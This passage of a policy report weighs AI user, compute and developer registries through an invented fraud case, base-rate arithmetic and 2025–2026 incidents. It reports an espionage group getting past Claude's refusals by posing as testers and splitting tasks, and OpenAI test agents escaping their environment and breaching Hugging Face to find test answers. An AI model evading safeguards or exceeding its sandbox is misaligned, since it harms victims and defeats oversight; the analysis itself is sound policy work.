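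They haven't used a registry yet. If the AI company verifies organisations, they learn from its identity record that account 7310 belongs to a small marketing firm, Northgate Leads, and that the office manager, Tom Reyes, verified it with his passport. Reyes explains that the director, Lena Brandt, asked him to do it and that he has never used the account. The sign-in records and the office computers support his story. The police arrest Brandt, whose name wasn't in the AI company's record, because the victim's money went to a bank account she controls.

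Without a registry, the AI company has only an email address, a prepaid card and an internet address that belongs to a service that hides users' locations. The police send legal requests to three more companies, one of them abroad, and wait. They can also trace the money, since the receiving bank had to identify its customer. They may well reach Brandt that way, but probably later than they would with a registry.

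| Step | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Noticing the fraud | The victim |
| Linking the messages to account 7310 | The police's message and the AI company's activity log |
| Linking account 7310 to Northgate Leads and Reyes | The registry, or else email, payment and internet records |
| Showing that Brandt used the account | Sign-in records, computers and interviews |
| Showing that Brandt received the money | Bank records |

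In either version, the AI company can close account 7310 and stop the messages as soon as it finds the reference number, even if it doesn't know the owner's name. The registry makes a difference afterwards, because Brandt would need another person's ID to open a new account.

A registry would also save the police time. Chocron and colleagues consider existing methods, which combine platform records, financial trails and legal requests, good enough for individual incidents. They are concerned about the number of cases, because one operator can run many agents at once and each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. Saving a month per case could matter a great deal if the police have 1,000 cases.

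Brandt could have avoided all this by running an open-weight model on her own computer. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their method, although it does cover open models that a company hosts for customers. The police could still have traced the money in Brandt's case.

### Tracing one account or trawling through all of them

The police in this case were tracing, which means they had separate evidence and looked up the one account it pointed to. Trawling means searching everyone's records for suspects without such a lead. An AI company might, for example, run an automated test on all its users' conversations and report anyone who looked like a criminal. Both can use the same logs and registry, but trawling puts many more innocent people under suspicion.

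The made-up reference number is unlikely to lead to the wrong account. Six random letters and digits can form about 2.2 billion combinations (36⁶). Even if 100,000 other sessions in those few minutes each contained a random code of the same form, the chance of an accidental match would be about 1 in 22,000.

A careful criminal might use software to rewrite incoming messages and remove odd-looking codes before they reach the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore tested signals that are harder to remove, such as the other person's mood, topic or style of writing. One of their experiments used 30 writing patterns. Suppose the police secretly choose five of these and count a session as a match if it contains at least three of the five. If the AI company recognises every pattern that gets through, the criminal's software would have to suppress 28 of the 30 to be sure of escaping. Suppressing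 15 would give it an even chance of escaping. But removing signals such as mood would probably make a fraudster's agent worse at fraud, because it couldn't tell whether its victim was angry or confused.

Angry customers are common, so these signals can also match an innocent session. The AI company would therefore return a ranked list of candidates for someone to examine. The search still covers only the sessions active at a particular time and begins with an act that somebody saw.

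Now suppose that an AI company has 50 million users, including 500 offenders, and trawls through all their conversations. Its test catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, but the test would be very accurate by most standards. It would flag 450 offenders and about 50,000 innocent people:

450 ÷ (450 + 50,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 flags would therefore be wrong. The same test gives a different result for a small group of vetted users.

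| | All users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 50,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Offenders among them | 500 | 5 |
| Offenders whom the test flags | 450 | 4.5 on average |
| Innocent people whom the test flags | About 50,000 | About 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 18% |

The test does better in the smaller group because we are assuming that offenders make up a larger share of it, 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Powerful tools may attract serious criminals, but good vetting should keep many of them out. If vetting brought the share down to 1 in 100,000, only 0.9% of the flags would be right in this group too. But the test would still flag only about 20 innocent people, so a few staff could review every case by hand, which nobody could do carefully for 50,000.

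For half the flags to be right among all 50 million users, the test could wrongly flag only about nine in every million innocent people. If a second test were added, its mistakes would in practice overlap with those of the first. A security researcher whose questions led the first test to flag them wrongly would probably be flagged by the second too. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, 405 offenders and about 50 innocent people would remain flagged, and 89% of the flags would be right.

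An identity record can help by showing, for example, that a hospital employs the researcher under investigation to test its network. So a registry may be more useful for clearing innocent people than for finding guilty ones, although an offender with a convincing cover story would also be cleared.

AI companies already look for suspicious use without a registry. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, they may scan conversations for signs of misuse and respond with anything from a warning to a ban. They can also check a user's identity after flagging the account. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the company's checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and were meant to let them appeal. This is better than an immediate ban, but an innocent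 person might have to hand over a passport scan because a test wrongly flagged them, and in the example above there would be about 50,000 such people.

### Cato's eight premises

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, set out in 2026 what someone must believe to support KYC rules for AI. In slightly simplified form, its eight premises are:

1. Americans are generally free to do business, and companies and customers decide what records to keep.
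2. Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime.
3. Other ways to reduce that risk are unavailable or inadequate.
4. Reducing it requires knowing more about the customer, so that detection and enforcement come in time.
5. It is possible to detect precisely when somebody makes such a transaction.
6. Detection won't collect unnecessary information, or nobody will misuse it.
7. Detecting illegal transactions will lead to enforcement.
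8. Enforcement will advance the common interest.

The Cato Institute disputes all but the first. On the third, for example, it argues that governments should first try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security. But an investigator would care most about the fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth, which cover detection and enforcement.

The Cato Institute gives an example similar to OpenAI's about the code's owner and the intruder. Someone testing the security of a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware gang enter the same prompt to map a network's exposed services. If the AI company asks about their purpose, only the tester will answer truthfully. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would therefore "filter for candor, more so than criminality". Criminals could also split a task across accounts or providers, as people divide bank deposits to stay below a reporting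 limit.

Supporters of registration could use the same example. If the prompts are identical, only information about the users can distinguish them, and a registry is one place to keep it. Lying is harder when the company asks for an accreditation or a client's reference and checks it, as Anthropic does for its Red Team tier, than when it takes an applicant's word. The hospital could confirm in one phone call whether it had hired the first user. A gang might still forge documents or take over a real security firm's account, but that takes more effort than lying on a form.

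Users can evade prompt monitoring by splitting up a task. Splitting is less of a problem for large training runs, because developers prefer thousands of chips with fast connections between them, as Egan and Heim explain. They still expect some customers to try to split training runs, which is one reason they want providers to share information.

The best reply to the fifth premise is that tracing doesn't depend on it. In the invented fraud case, nobody had to pick out a suspicious transaction from millions, because the victim reported the fraud. The Cato Institute supports its argument by pointing out that very few bank reports lead to an investigation. But banks must report large numbers of customers whom nobody suspects, while a registry that stays with the AI company until police present a legal order and an account number would produce no such reports. The fourth premise holds only in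 part. The police could have found Brandt without the registry, but it would probably have taken longer.

The Cato Institute objects that many offenders will be abroad, where an American subpoena is hard to enforce. Agencies that lack money and staff may then avoid difficult cases and pursue startups instead. Supporters have a fairly good answer to the first point, because an AI company or compute provider can cut off a foreign customer without arresting anyone. Egan and Heim want regulators to be able to order such cutoffs. The offender goes unpunished and may switch to an open-weight model, but loses access to the provider's best systems.

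Supporters of a registry have a weaker answer on staffing. Egan and Heim call for a new unit in the Department of Commerce and suggest that it carry out spot checks. That is feasible while few customers buy enough computing power to be covered, but it would be much harder with millions of chatbot users. Supporters and critics largely agree about small groups, since the Cato Institute accepts that know-your-customer (KYC) checks may make sense when a company gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

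## Would a registry have helped in known AI cases?

In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, investigators identified the party responsible, or at least a suspect, without a registry of access. A registry of users would probably have made a clear difference in only one case, in which companies opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model. It would have made the copying harder but would not have revealed who was behind it.

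### The espionage group that posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It calls the attackers GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored them.

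Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around that by claiming to be security firm employees testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. But the group's software made several requests per second at its busiest, and the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities.

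The activity log therefore exposed the group, as in most of the examples so far, but an identity check might have tested its cover story earlier. In 2025 the operators only had to convince Claude. Under the rules Anthropic introduced for security testers in October 2026, they would also have had to convince Anthropic's staff, for instance with an accreditation or a client's reference.

It's hard to say whether that would have stopped the group. The stricter rules apply to people who want Claude to relax its safeguards, and the group might not have needed that for many of its small tasks. A state can also set up a real security firm, wait a year and find it some real clients. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced, so the group could probably have afforded to do this.

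A registry might also have shortened the ten days by linking accounts that shared a passport or a company number, unless the group had used a different front person for each account.

Anthropic doesn't explain what evidence it used to attribute the operation to the Chinese state. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, notes that the company received some criticism online for being vague. Without knowing the evidence, outsiders can't judge how much a name on file would have added. A name would have been unlikely to lead to an arrest if the person was in China and working for the government. It would also have identified only part of the operation, since Anthropic found signs that the group handed its access to victims' systems to other teams.

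The other kinds of registry would not have helped. GTG-1002 didn't train a model, so it didn't need to rent computing power on the scale that know-your-customer (KYC) proposals cover. A registry of developers would have listed Anthropic, which had already said that the group was using its model.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's reply. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to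 DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. These resellers run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

Anthropic identified the three companies from internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the technical details to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched them to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its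 traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and its post defends American export controls on chips, so it isn't neutral. But if its account is right, it traced the copying to three companies, and in one case to individual researchers, without checking users' identity documents. A registry of users might have been worse at this, because it would have listed the people who opened accounts for the resellers, and they might have known nothing about DeepSeek.

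A registry could have made the copying more expensive, though. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Suppose Anthropic had required a separate, verified person for every account, as OpenAI now does when it verifies organisations. The resellers would have had to find 24,000 people, forge 24,000 identities or manage with fewer accounts. If they paid each person $30 (an invented price), the total would be $720,000, which a company that trains large models could afford. But each time Anthropic banned an account, they would need another person to replace it.

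They might instead have used 1,000 accounts with 16,000 exchanges each. That would have saved money on identities but made each account stand out much more in the activity logs. Identity checks and monitoring therefore work better together here than either does alone, because evading one makes it harder to evade the other.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, rather than for every user. People setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited these three routes most often. Anthropic also improved its monitoring and began sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

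A registry of compute customers would have helped little. Training a model on copied answers still takes advanced chips, and a cloud company's records could show that one of the three had rented some, but not where its training data came from. Some proposed registries of developers do ask about training data, but a company that had copied a competitor's model could leave that out. An American registry would also have needed China's cooperation to cover these developers.

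### The attacks on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into the systems of several South Korean financial firms. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) named at least five victims. Shinhan Bank reported that the attack had exposed the names, telephone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. Two other large banks reported 119 and 89 affected customers. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* counted at least nine targeted banks, including some known only from local media reports.

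The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs an AI model to look for weaknesses in a network. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, and Grok 4.6, a closed American one.

The best lead came from folders the attacker had carelessly left openly readable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, CrowdStrike linked the attacks to one internet address and found one such folder there. A document in it pointed to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders contained records of the attacker's Claude Code sessions. CrowdStrike therefore had an activity log without asking an AI company for one.

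In one session the attacker asked for help with a CV for a security researcher and supplied an age, an education, a Telegram account and a city in the Chinese province of Guangdong. CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker, but *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*, in The Straits Times, reported the company's warning that the details could not definitively identify anyone. The attacker first entered a birth date that implied an age of 19, and later gave an age of 26. A man who answered the telephone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter. South Korean police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but the attacker had used most of them to hide the real source.

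A verified identity would be much better evidence than an unverified CV, but it isn't clear which company would have held that identity. Claude Code can run other companies' models, and accounts differ on whether the attacker also used Claude itself. Anthropic would have a customer record if the attacker signed in to Claude, but if Claude Code was only passing requests to Grok or GLM, the useful record would be with whoever supplied those models.

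The same is true of DeepSeek's model, which the attacker used for most of the work. If the attacker reached it through DeepSeek's own service, the company might have a telephone number linked to a verified identity, because China's real-name rules require many services to collect something like this. If the attacker ran a copy on a private or rented computer, DeepSeek would have no record of it.

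The company that rented out the Hong Kong server presumably knows who paid for it. But Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered the rental, because it applies only to large purchases of AI computing power and an ordinary server is far too small. The stalled American rule on foreign cloud customers had no such threshold, but it would have covered only American companies and their foreign resellers. A similar rule in Hong Kong might have given investigators the name of the attacker, or of someone who had rented the server on the attacker's behalf.

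Another Korean case had a clearer ending. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes a group that allegedly stole 8.2 million records and demanded money from 38 of its victims. Police began investigating after one victim complained, used their own AI system to search evidence and logs from the attacked organisations, and caught all seven suspects within four months. The article doesn't credit any AI company's customer records with helping the investigation. The group had also phoned victims and tried to collect money, which tends to leave evidence that a purely technical intrusion does not.

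### OpenAI's own agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. But according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't know which model had powered the attack. It couldn't even tell whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model.

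The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, the agents had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's.

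For part of that time, the two companies were investigating the same intrusion without realising it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an internal alarm led OpenAI's staff to trace the activity to the hacking test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another service. When OpenAI told Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

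OpenAI could have noticed sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in the test, and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

No registry of users could have contained the culprit, because there was no outside user. Customer records at other companies might have misled the police, because during the attack the agents got into four accounts on four other services with credentials they had found exposed online. The police would have found the names of those accounts' owners first, although the owners' only fault was failing to keep a password or key secret.

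With a registry of developers, officials could have sent Hugging Face's evidence to every registered developer on 16 July and asked each to check whether its own systems were involved. That would have saved four days at most, since OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. It might have saved no time, because OpenAI already knew about the break-in by 17 July and evidently didn't suspect its own agents until its alarm went off. Asking about a specific server name would have been more useful than a general request, but officials could have done that only if Hugging Face had already found the name and passed it on.

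The case did show that a registry of vetted users could help the victim of an attack investigate it, even if it doesn't help catch the attacker. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material looked like an attack. Its staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, it might have started its analysis sooner. The gain would have been small, because the open model completed the analysis within hours, and using it kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

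### When the name on file is the wrong one

The people behind the accounts in the GTG-1002 and copied-outputs cases had good reason to use somebody else's identity. They could pay a front person, forge a document, or take over an account that an honest person had already verified.

In August 2026, attackers took over some Claude users' accounts without needing their passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026). Malicious software on the users' computers had copied the small files that keep a browser signed in, and Anthropic's systems treated anyone with a copy as the real user. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at sign-in, didn't help because the users had already signed in. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges.

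Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced hijacked accounts to services that pool them and resell access cheaply, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. Several strangers may use one person's account, each for a different purpose. If AI companies reserve more abilities for verified users, verified accounts will presumably become more valuable to thieves.

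The name investigators find in the registry may belong to a victim whose account was stolen. An honest owner can still help by handing over an infected computer, since the malicious software on it may lead back to the thief. But investigators need to know that the owner was hacked, and an innocent person may have trouble proving it.

### When the record is in another country

Three of the four cases involved people or companies that investigators placed in China, with varying confidence. South Korean police can't order a Chinese AI company or a Hong Kong server company to open its customer records. They have to ask the authorities there, who may take months or refuse. China identifies users more thoroughly than the United States does, so the record that would solve the Korean case may well exist, but it is of little use to the police until they can see it.

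Offenders an American company turns away can also switch to a foreign provider with weaker checks. Agreements between governments could narrow this gap by setting common checks and deadlines for answering requests. They would work best against ordinary criminals, whom most governments want to catch. A government is unlikely to help identify hackers it employs.

### How long before an open model can do the same?

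A registry of users controls access to an AI capability only until an open-weight model matches it, because running an open-weight model doesn't require an account. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open one's.

Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of security flaw in January, and its developer offers this ability only to verified users. If an open-weight model can do the same in July, the registry has controlled access for six months. If the developer instead released the model to everybody in January and took two months to set up its checks, the registry has controlled access for only four months. A more thorough check wouldn't lengthen this period, because from July an offender can use the open-weight model instead.

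The protection therefore lasts at most as long as the lag. It can end earlier if somebody steals the model's weights or a competitor offers a similar model without checks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate is now a year old, and it describes general ability rather than skill in hacking or biology. Open models may catch up sooner in some fields than in others, so the average is a poor guide to the gap in any one of them.

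The cases loosely suggest something similar for cyberattacks. In September 2025 GTG-1002 used Claude, a closed model, to run much of its campaign. A year later the attacker in South Korea relied mainly on an open-weight model. The campaigns had different targets and probably differed in difficulty, and the second attacker had some help from a closed model. But whatever protection a registry of Claude users might have offered in 2025, it would have done little in 2026 against somebody who could use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

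Some protection remains after an open model catches up with the closed ones. The best open models need expensive hardware and some skill to run, which puts off casual offenders. Old registry entries can also help solve crimes committed through an account before the open model came out. And the closed models will have improved by then, so a registry can still cover the capabilities that only they have.

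The value of a few months depends on what defenders do with them. A software company that gets early access to a model can find and repair many flaws before criminals have an equally good model. A hospital that updates its systems once a year may still be exposed when the open model is released. Three months is also very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Copying Claude may also shorten the lag. Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time, and all three companies it accused have published open-weight models. If identity checks slowed copying, they could lengthen the lag and give every registry of users more time to work. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges don't show that copying contributed to the model used in South Korea.

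The table shows whether each kind of registry would have helped to identify or stop those responsible in the four cases.

| Case | Registry of users | Registry of compute customers | Registry of developers or licence holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Unknown: vetting might have exposed the cover story, but a state can create a convincing front | Would not have helped: the group used Anthropic's model and didn't train one | Would not have helped: Anthropic was already known |
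| Copying of Claude, reported in 2026 | Helped: replacing banned accounts would have cost more | Would not have helped: rental records don't show where training data came from | Would not have helped: it would have relied on the companies to report themselves |
| South Korean financial firms, 2026 | Unknown: it depends on how the attacker reached the models and who could see the records | Unknown: only a scheme that covered small foreign servers could have named a customer | Would not have helped: the attacker was a user of existing models |
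| Hugging Face, 2026 | Would not have helped: there was no outside user | Would not have helped: the agents belonged to a known developer | Unknown: it might have saved up to four days |

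## What do older registries show?

Banks, phone companies, gun dealers and laboratories have kept registries for decades. There is much better evidence on how often investigators consult these records than on how much crime the records prevent. Where the evidence points to a benefit, the benefit usually comes from investigators following up a lead they already had.

### Banks and their 28.7 million reports

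American banks must check their customers' identities and report some transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A bank files a suspicious-activity report if a transaction might involve a crime. It files a cash report if a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nobody suspects anything. Police and other agencies with access can search these reports in a central database.

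The Cato Institute argues against customer checks for AI partly by citing three figures from this system: $59 billion in yearly costs, 28 million reports, and only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency (figures from Anthony 2026, *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*).

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 21.5 million cash reports, 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, 1.8 million reports on foreign bank accounts and about 550,000 others. Cash reports, which don't require any suspicion, make up three-quarters of the total.

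The number of investigations is somewhat too low. Anthony had no count for 2025, so he estimated from earlier years that the IRS had opened 2,631 criminal investigations. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives 1,412 non-tax cases and 1,380 tax cases, or 2,792 altogether. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of them began with a bank report or a similar filing:

2,792 × 0.117 ≈ 327

Anthony also seems to have counted only the investigations that began with a suspicious-activity report. These made up 89.3% of the 11.7%, according to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. Multiplying 2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 gives almost exactly 275. The correction doesn't help the banking system's defenders much, because 327 investigations is still one for every 88,000 reports.

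The $59 billion is harder to interpret. It comes from a survey published by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, and covers the cost of complying with financial-crime rules in general. That is about $2,000 per report, so most of the money presumably pays for other work, such as checking customers and monitoring transactions. The IRS is only one of several hundred agencies that use the reports, so dividing the $59 billion by 275 would be misleading.

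### How investigators use the bank reports

The official figures look much better when they measure how often investigators consult the reports rather than how often a report starts a case. IRS investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases in 2025, and 88.6% of the investigations they opened had at least one report on the main suspect. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches by all agencies. It also counted 5,957 people arrested by the FBI who were "tied to" reports, but it doesn't explain what the tie was.

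Even when a suspect has a report on file, the report may not have helped the case, because the IRS tends to investigate people who handle a lot of money, and such people generate reports whether or not they commit crimes. The IRS also cites a 98% conviction rate for cases with these reports in 2023–2025, compared with 89% for all its cases in 2025. But if nearly nine in ten prosecutions had a report, the rest would need a conviction rate of only about 19% for both figures to describe the same cases. The two rates probably cover different cases or use different methods.

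The best independent evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database, and 60% replied. GAO estimated that 96% of agencies had used cash reports in the previous three years and that 91% considered them important. But about 91% said they could have used ordinary bank records instead, 51% with similar efficiency and 40% with less.

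GAO also found that agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports from 2014–2023. This is an imperfect measure of use, because an investigator can read a summary without opening the report, or download 5,000 reports and read none of them. Some agencies also keep copies in their own systems. When GAO included most of those copies, it found agencies had opened less than 3% of the reports during 2023.

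Nobody can say how many cases the reports helped to solve, because agencies rarely keep track. Only 23 agencies described to GAO how they tracked their use of cash reports, and only two of those tracked results such as convictions. FinCEN's own survey is weaker evidence, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make it less useful. In the survey, 86% of users said the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination. This figure and the 11.7% can both be true, because a user may have opened one case from a report and 20 from other sources, though Anthony sees a contradiction.

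Anthony thinks the evidence shows that reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a crime, so police should get a warrant for the bank's own records. The IRS thinks it shows that the reports contribute to nearly every case. In IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026), its chief calls the reports "often the first signal that something isn't right". The 11.7% figure doesn't support "often", but the large number of searches suggests that investigators find the database convenient.

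Anthony also recounts a conversation with a former director of FinCEN, who had asked the FBI what it used the data for. The FBI said it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony dismissively compares this to a phone book. A registry of AI users would offer investigators roughly the same thing, which they could also get by asking the company about one account.

### What AI companies could borrow from banks

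Another banking procedure would suit AI better than mass reporting. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, an agency with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can send a suspect's name to banks through FinCEN. Each bank then searches its own records. In 2025 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people or organisations, and FinCEN counted 64,259 positive responses, about nine per name. AI companies could answer similar requests without sending everybody's records to a central database. But the procedure starts with a name, so it would help police find a known suspect's other accounts but would not identify an unknown user.

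The cash reports are a less promising model. Banks have a clear threshold of $10,000, but nobody has an equally clear test for a suspicious prompt. Criminals often split their deposits to stay below the threshold, and banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected splitting each year from 2019 to 2023. Officials told GAO that the rule is useful because splitting deposits attracts attention. Splitting an attack plan among several AI companies may not attract attention in the same way.

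The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972, worth about $72,880 in 2023 prices, and it has not been updated since. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. A fixed threshold for computing power could also cover more companies over time, since many more will probably be able to afford today's largest training runs in ten years. New York's additional revenue threshold reduces this risk.

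### Phone cards in 157 countries

A prepaid SIM card connects a phone to a network without a contract. Many governments require buyers to show identification, so that police who have a phone number can ask the operator for a name. According to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*, 157 governments had some form of this rule by early 2021. SIM registration is probably the closest precedent for registering every chatbot user, because it covers a cheap everyday product that almost all buyers want for lawful reasons.

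There is very little evidence that mandatory SIM card registration reduces crime. GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, found none in *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) and again in *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016). Its members have a reason to doubt the value of registration because they have to pay for it. But the European Commission also asked EU countries for evidence of actual or potential benefits in 2012, and Privacy International reports that it concluded there was none for criminal investigations. *Missed Connections*, a law-journal article, describes governments' evidence as largely anecdotal and points to case studies in which registration had the opposite effect.

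Mexico is the example that critics cite most. It repealed registration after three years, and Cerillion's *From Anonymity to Accountability* reports that extortion rose by 40% while the rule was in force. Cerillion sells software to telecoms companies, and its article says that criminals used up to 18 SIM cards in a single extortion scheme. The increase doesn't show that registration caused extortion or even that it failed to prevent some. Mexico was in the middle of a drug war, and extortion might have risen faster without the rule. (Its legislature approved a new phone registry in 2021, which the Supreme Court struck down a year later.)

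A convincing study would compare similar countries before and after only some of them introduced registration. Such a study is difficult because a government usually imposes registration on the whole country at once, and may do so because crime is already rising. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't prove that registration has no effect. Registration might also help police solve crimes without reducing crime, and national crime rates wouldn't show that benefit.

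The harm to people without documents is clearer, although its size is also uncertain. Privacy International's *SIM Card Registration* explains that the poorest people in some countries often can't buy or register a SIM card because they have no identification, and that undocumented migrants can have the same difficulty. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* says refugees can have it too. It also warns of an underground market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards, which may let criminals get SIM cards even where refugees can't.

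Governments have mostly made SIM registration rules stricter. Comparitech's *SIM Card Registration Laws* lists India and Argentina among countries that introduced or strengthened biometric checks, such as photographs or fingerprints. Mauritius was the only country to withdraw its requirement in the same round of changes. It did so in December 2024 and ordered operators to delete the photographs they had stored.

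Phone registries have one advantage over AI registries, because a threatening call usually leaves a number on the victim's phone that the police can take to the operator. A threatening letter written by an AI model usually carries no account number. AI services that identify users by telephone number, as many do in China, also inherit any false names in the phone company's records.

### Tracing guns without a central registry

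When American police recover a gun, they can send its serial number to the National Tracing Center, part of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). According to NBC Chicago, the centre's staff contact the manufacturer or importer, then the wholesaler, then the shop that first sold the gun, which looks up the buyer. When NBC Chicago visited, the centre expected more than 540,000 requests that year.

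The staff need all these calls because there is no national registry of gun owners. The Gun Control Act of 1968 made dealers get a federal licence and record buyers' names. NCJA's *To Perform Routine Gun Traces, ATF Now Needs Two Weeks* explains that a 1986 law then prohibited federal law enforcement from using "any system of registration" for guns, owners or sales. NRA-ILA (2022), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argues that leaving the records with dealers protects owners from government abuse. That seems fair, as does the complaint from Giffords, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, that the resulting process is slow and cumbersome.

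The government nevertheless holds many of these records, because dealers who go out of business must send theirs to ATF. WTHR's *Tracing firearms* reported that about 28,000 boxes were waiting to be processed. ATF's contractors convert digital files into images that staff can't search electronically, so that the collection doesn't become a searchable registry. NCJA put the time for a routine trace at two weeks.

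A newer system is faster and still restricts what the government can look up. Many large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers let the tracing centre query their electronic sales records directly. The data stays with the company, and ATF can search it only by serial number. An official can therefore find out where a particular gun went, but can't use the system to list every gun a particular person bought.

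AI companies could copy this restriction by accepting searches for an account number or a session code, but refusing searches for everyone who asked about a topic. They would need to finish traces in less than two weeks, though. If a company deletes its activity logs after 30 days, a two-week trace would use almost half the time investigators have.

A trace normally ends with the first person who bought the gun from a shop, who may have sold it or had it stolen years earlier. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, quotes an ATF warning that a trace alone doesn't mean the dealer or buyer broke the law. Similarly, tracing misuse to an AI account doesn't mean the account holder was responsible, because the account may have been hijacked. The 540,000 requests reflect police demand for traces, not how many crimes the traces solve.

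American gun law also separates checking someone from registering them. Giffords notes that federal law requires background-check records to be destroyed after 24 hours, although the dealer keeps the record of the sale. An AI company could likewise check a passport and delete the copy, as long as it kept enough information to recognise banned users.

### Gun permits and Canada's abandoned registry

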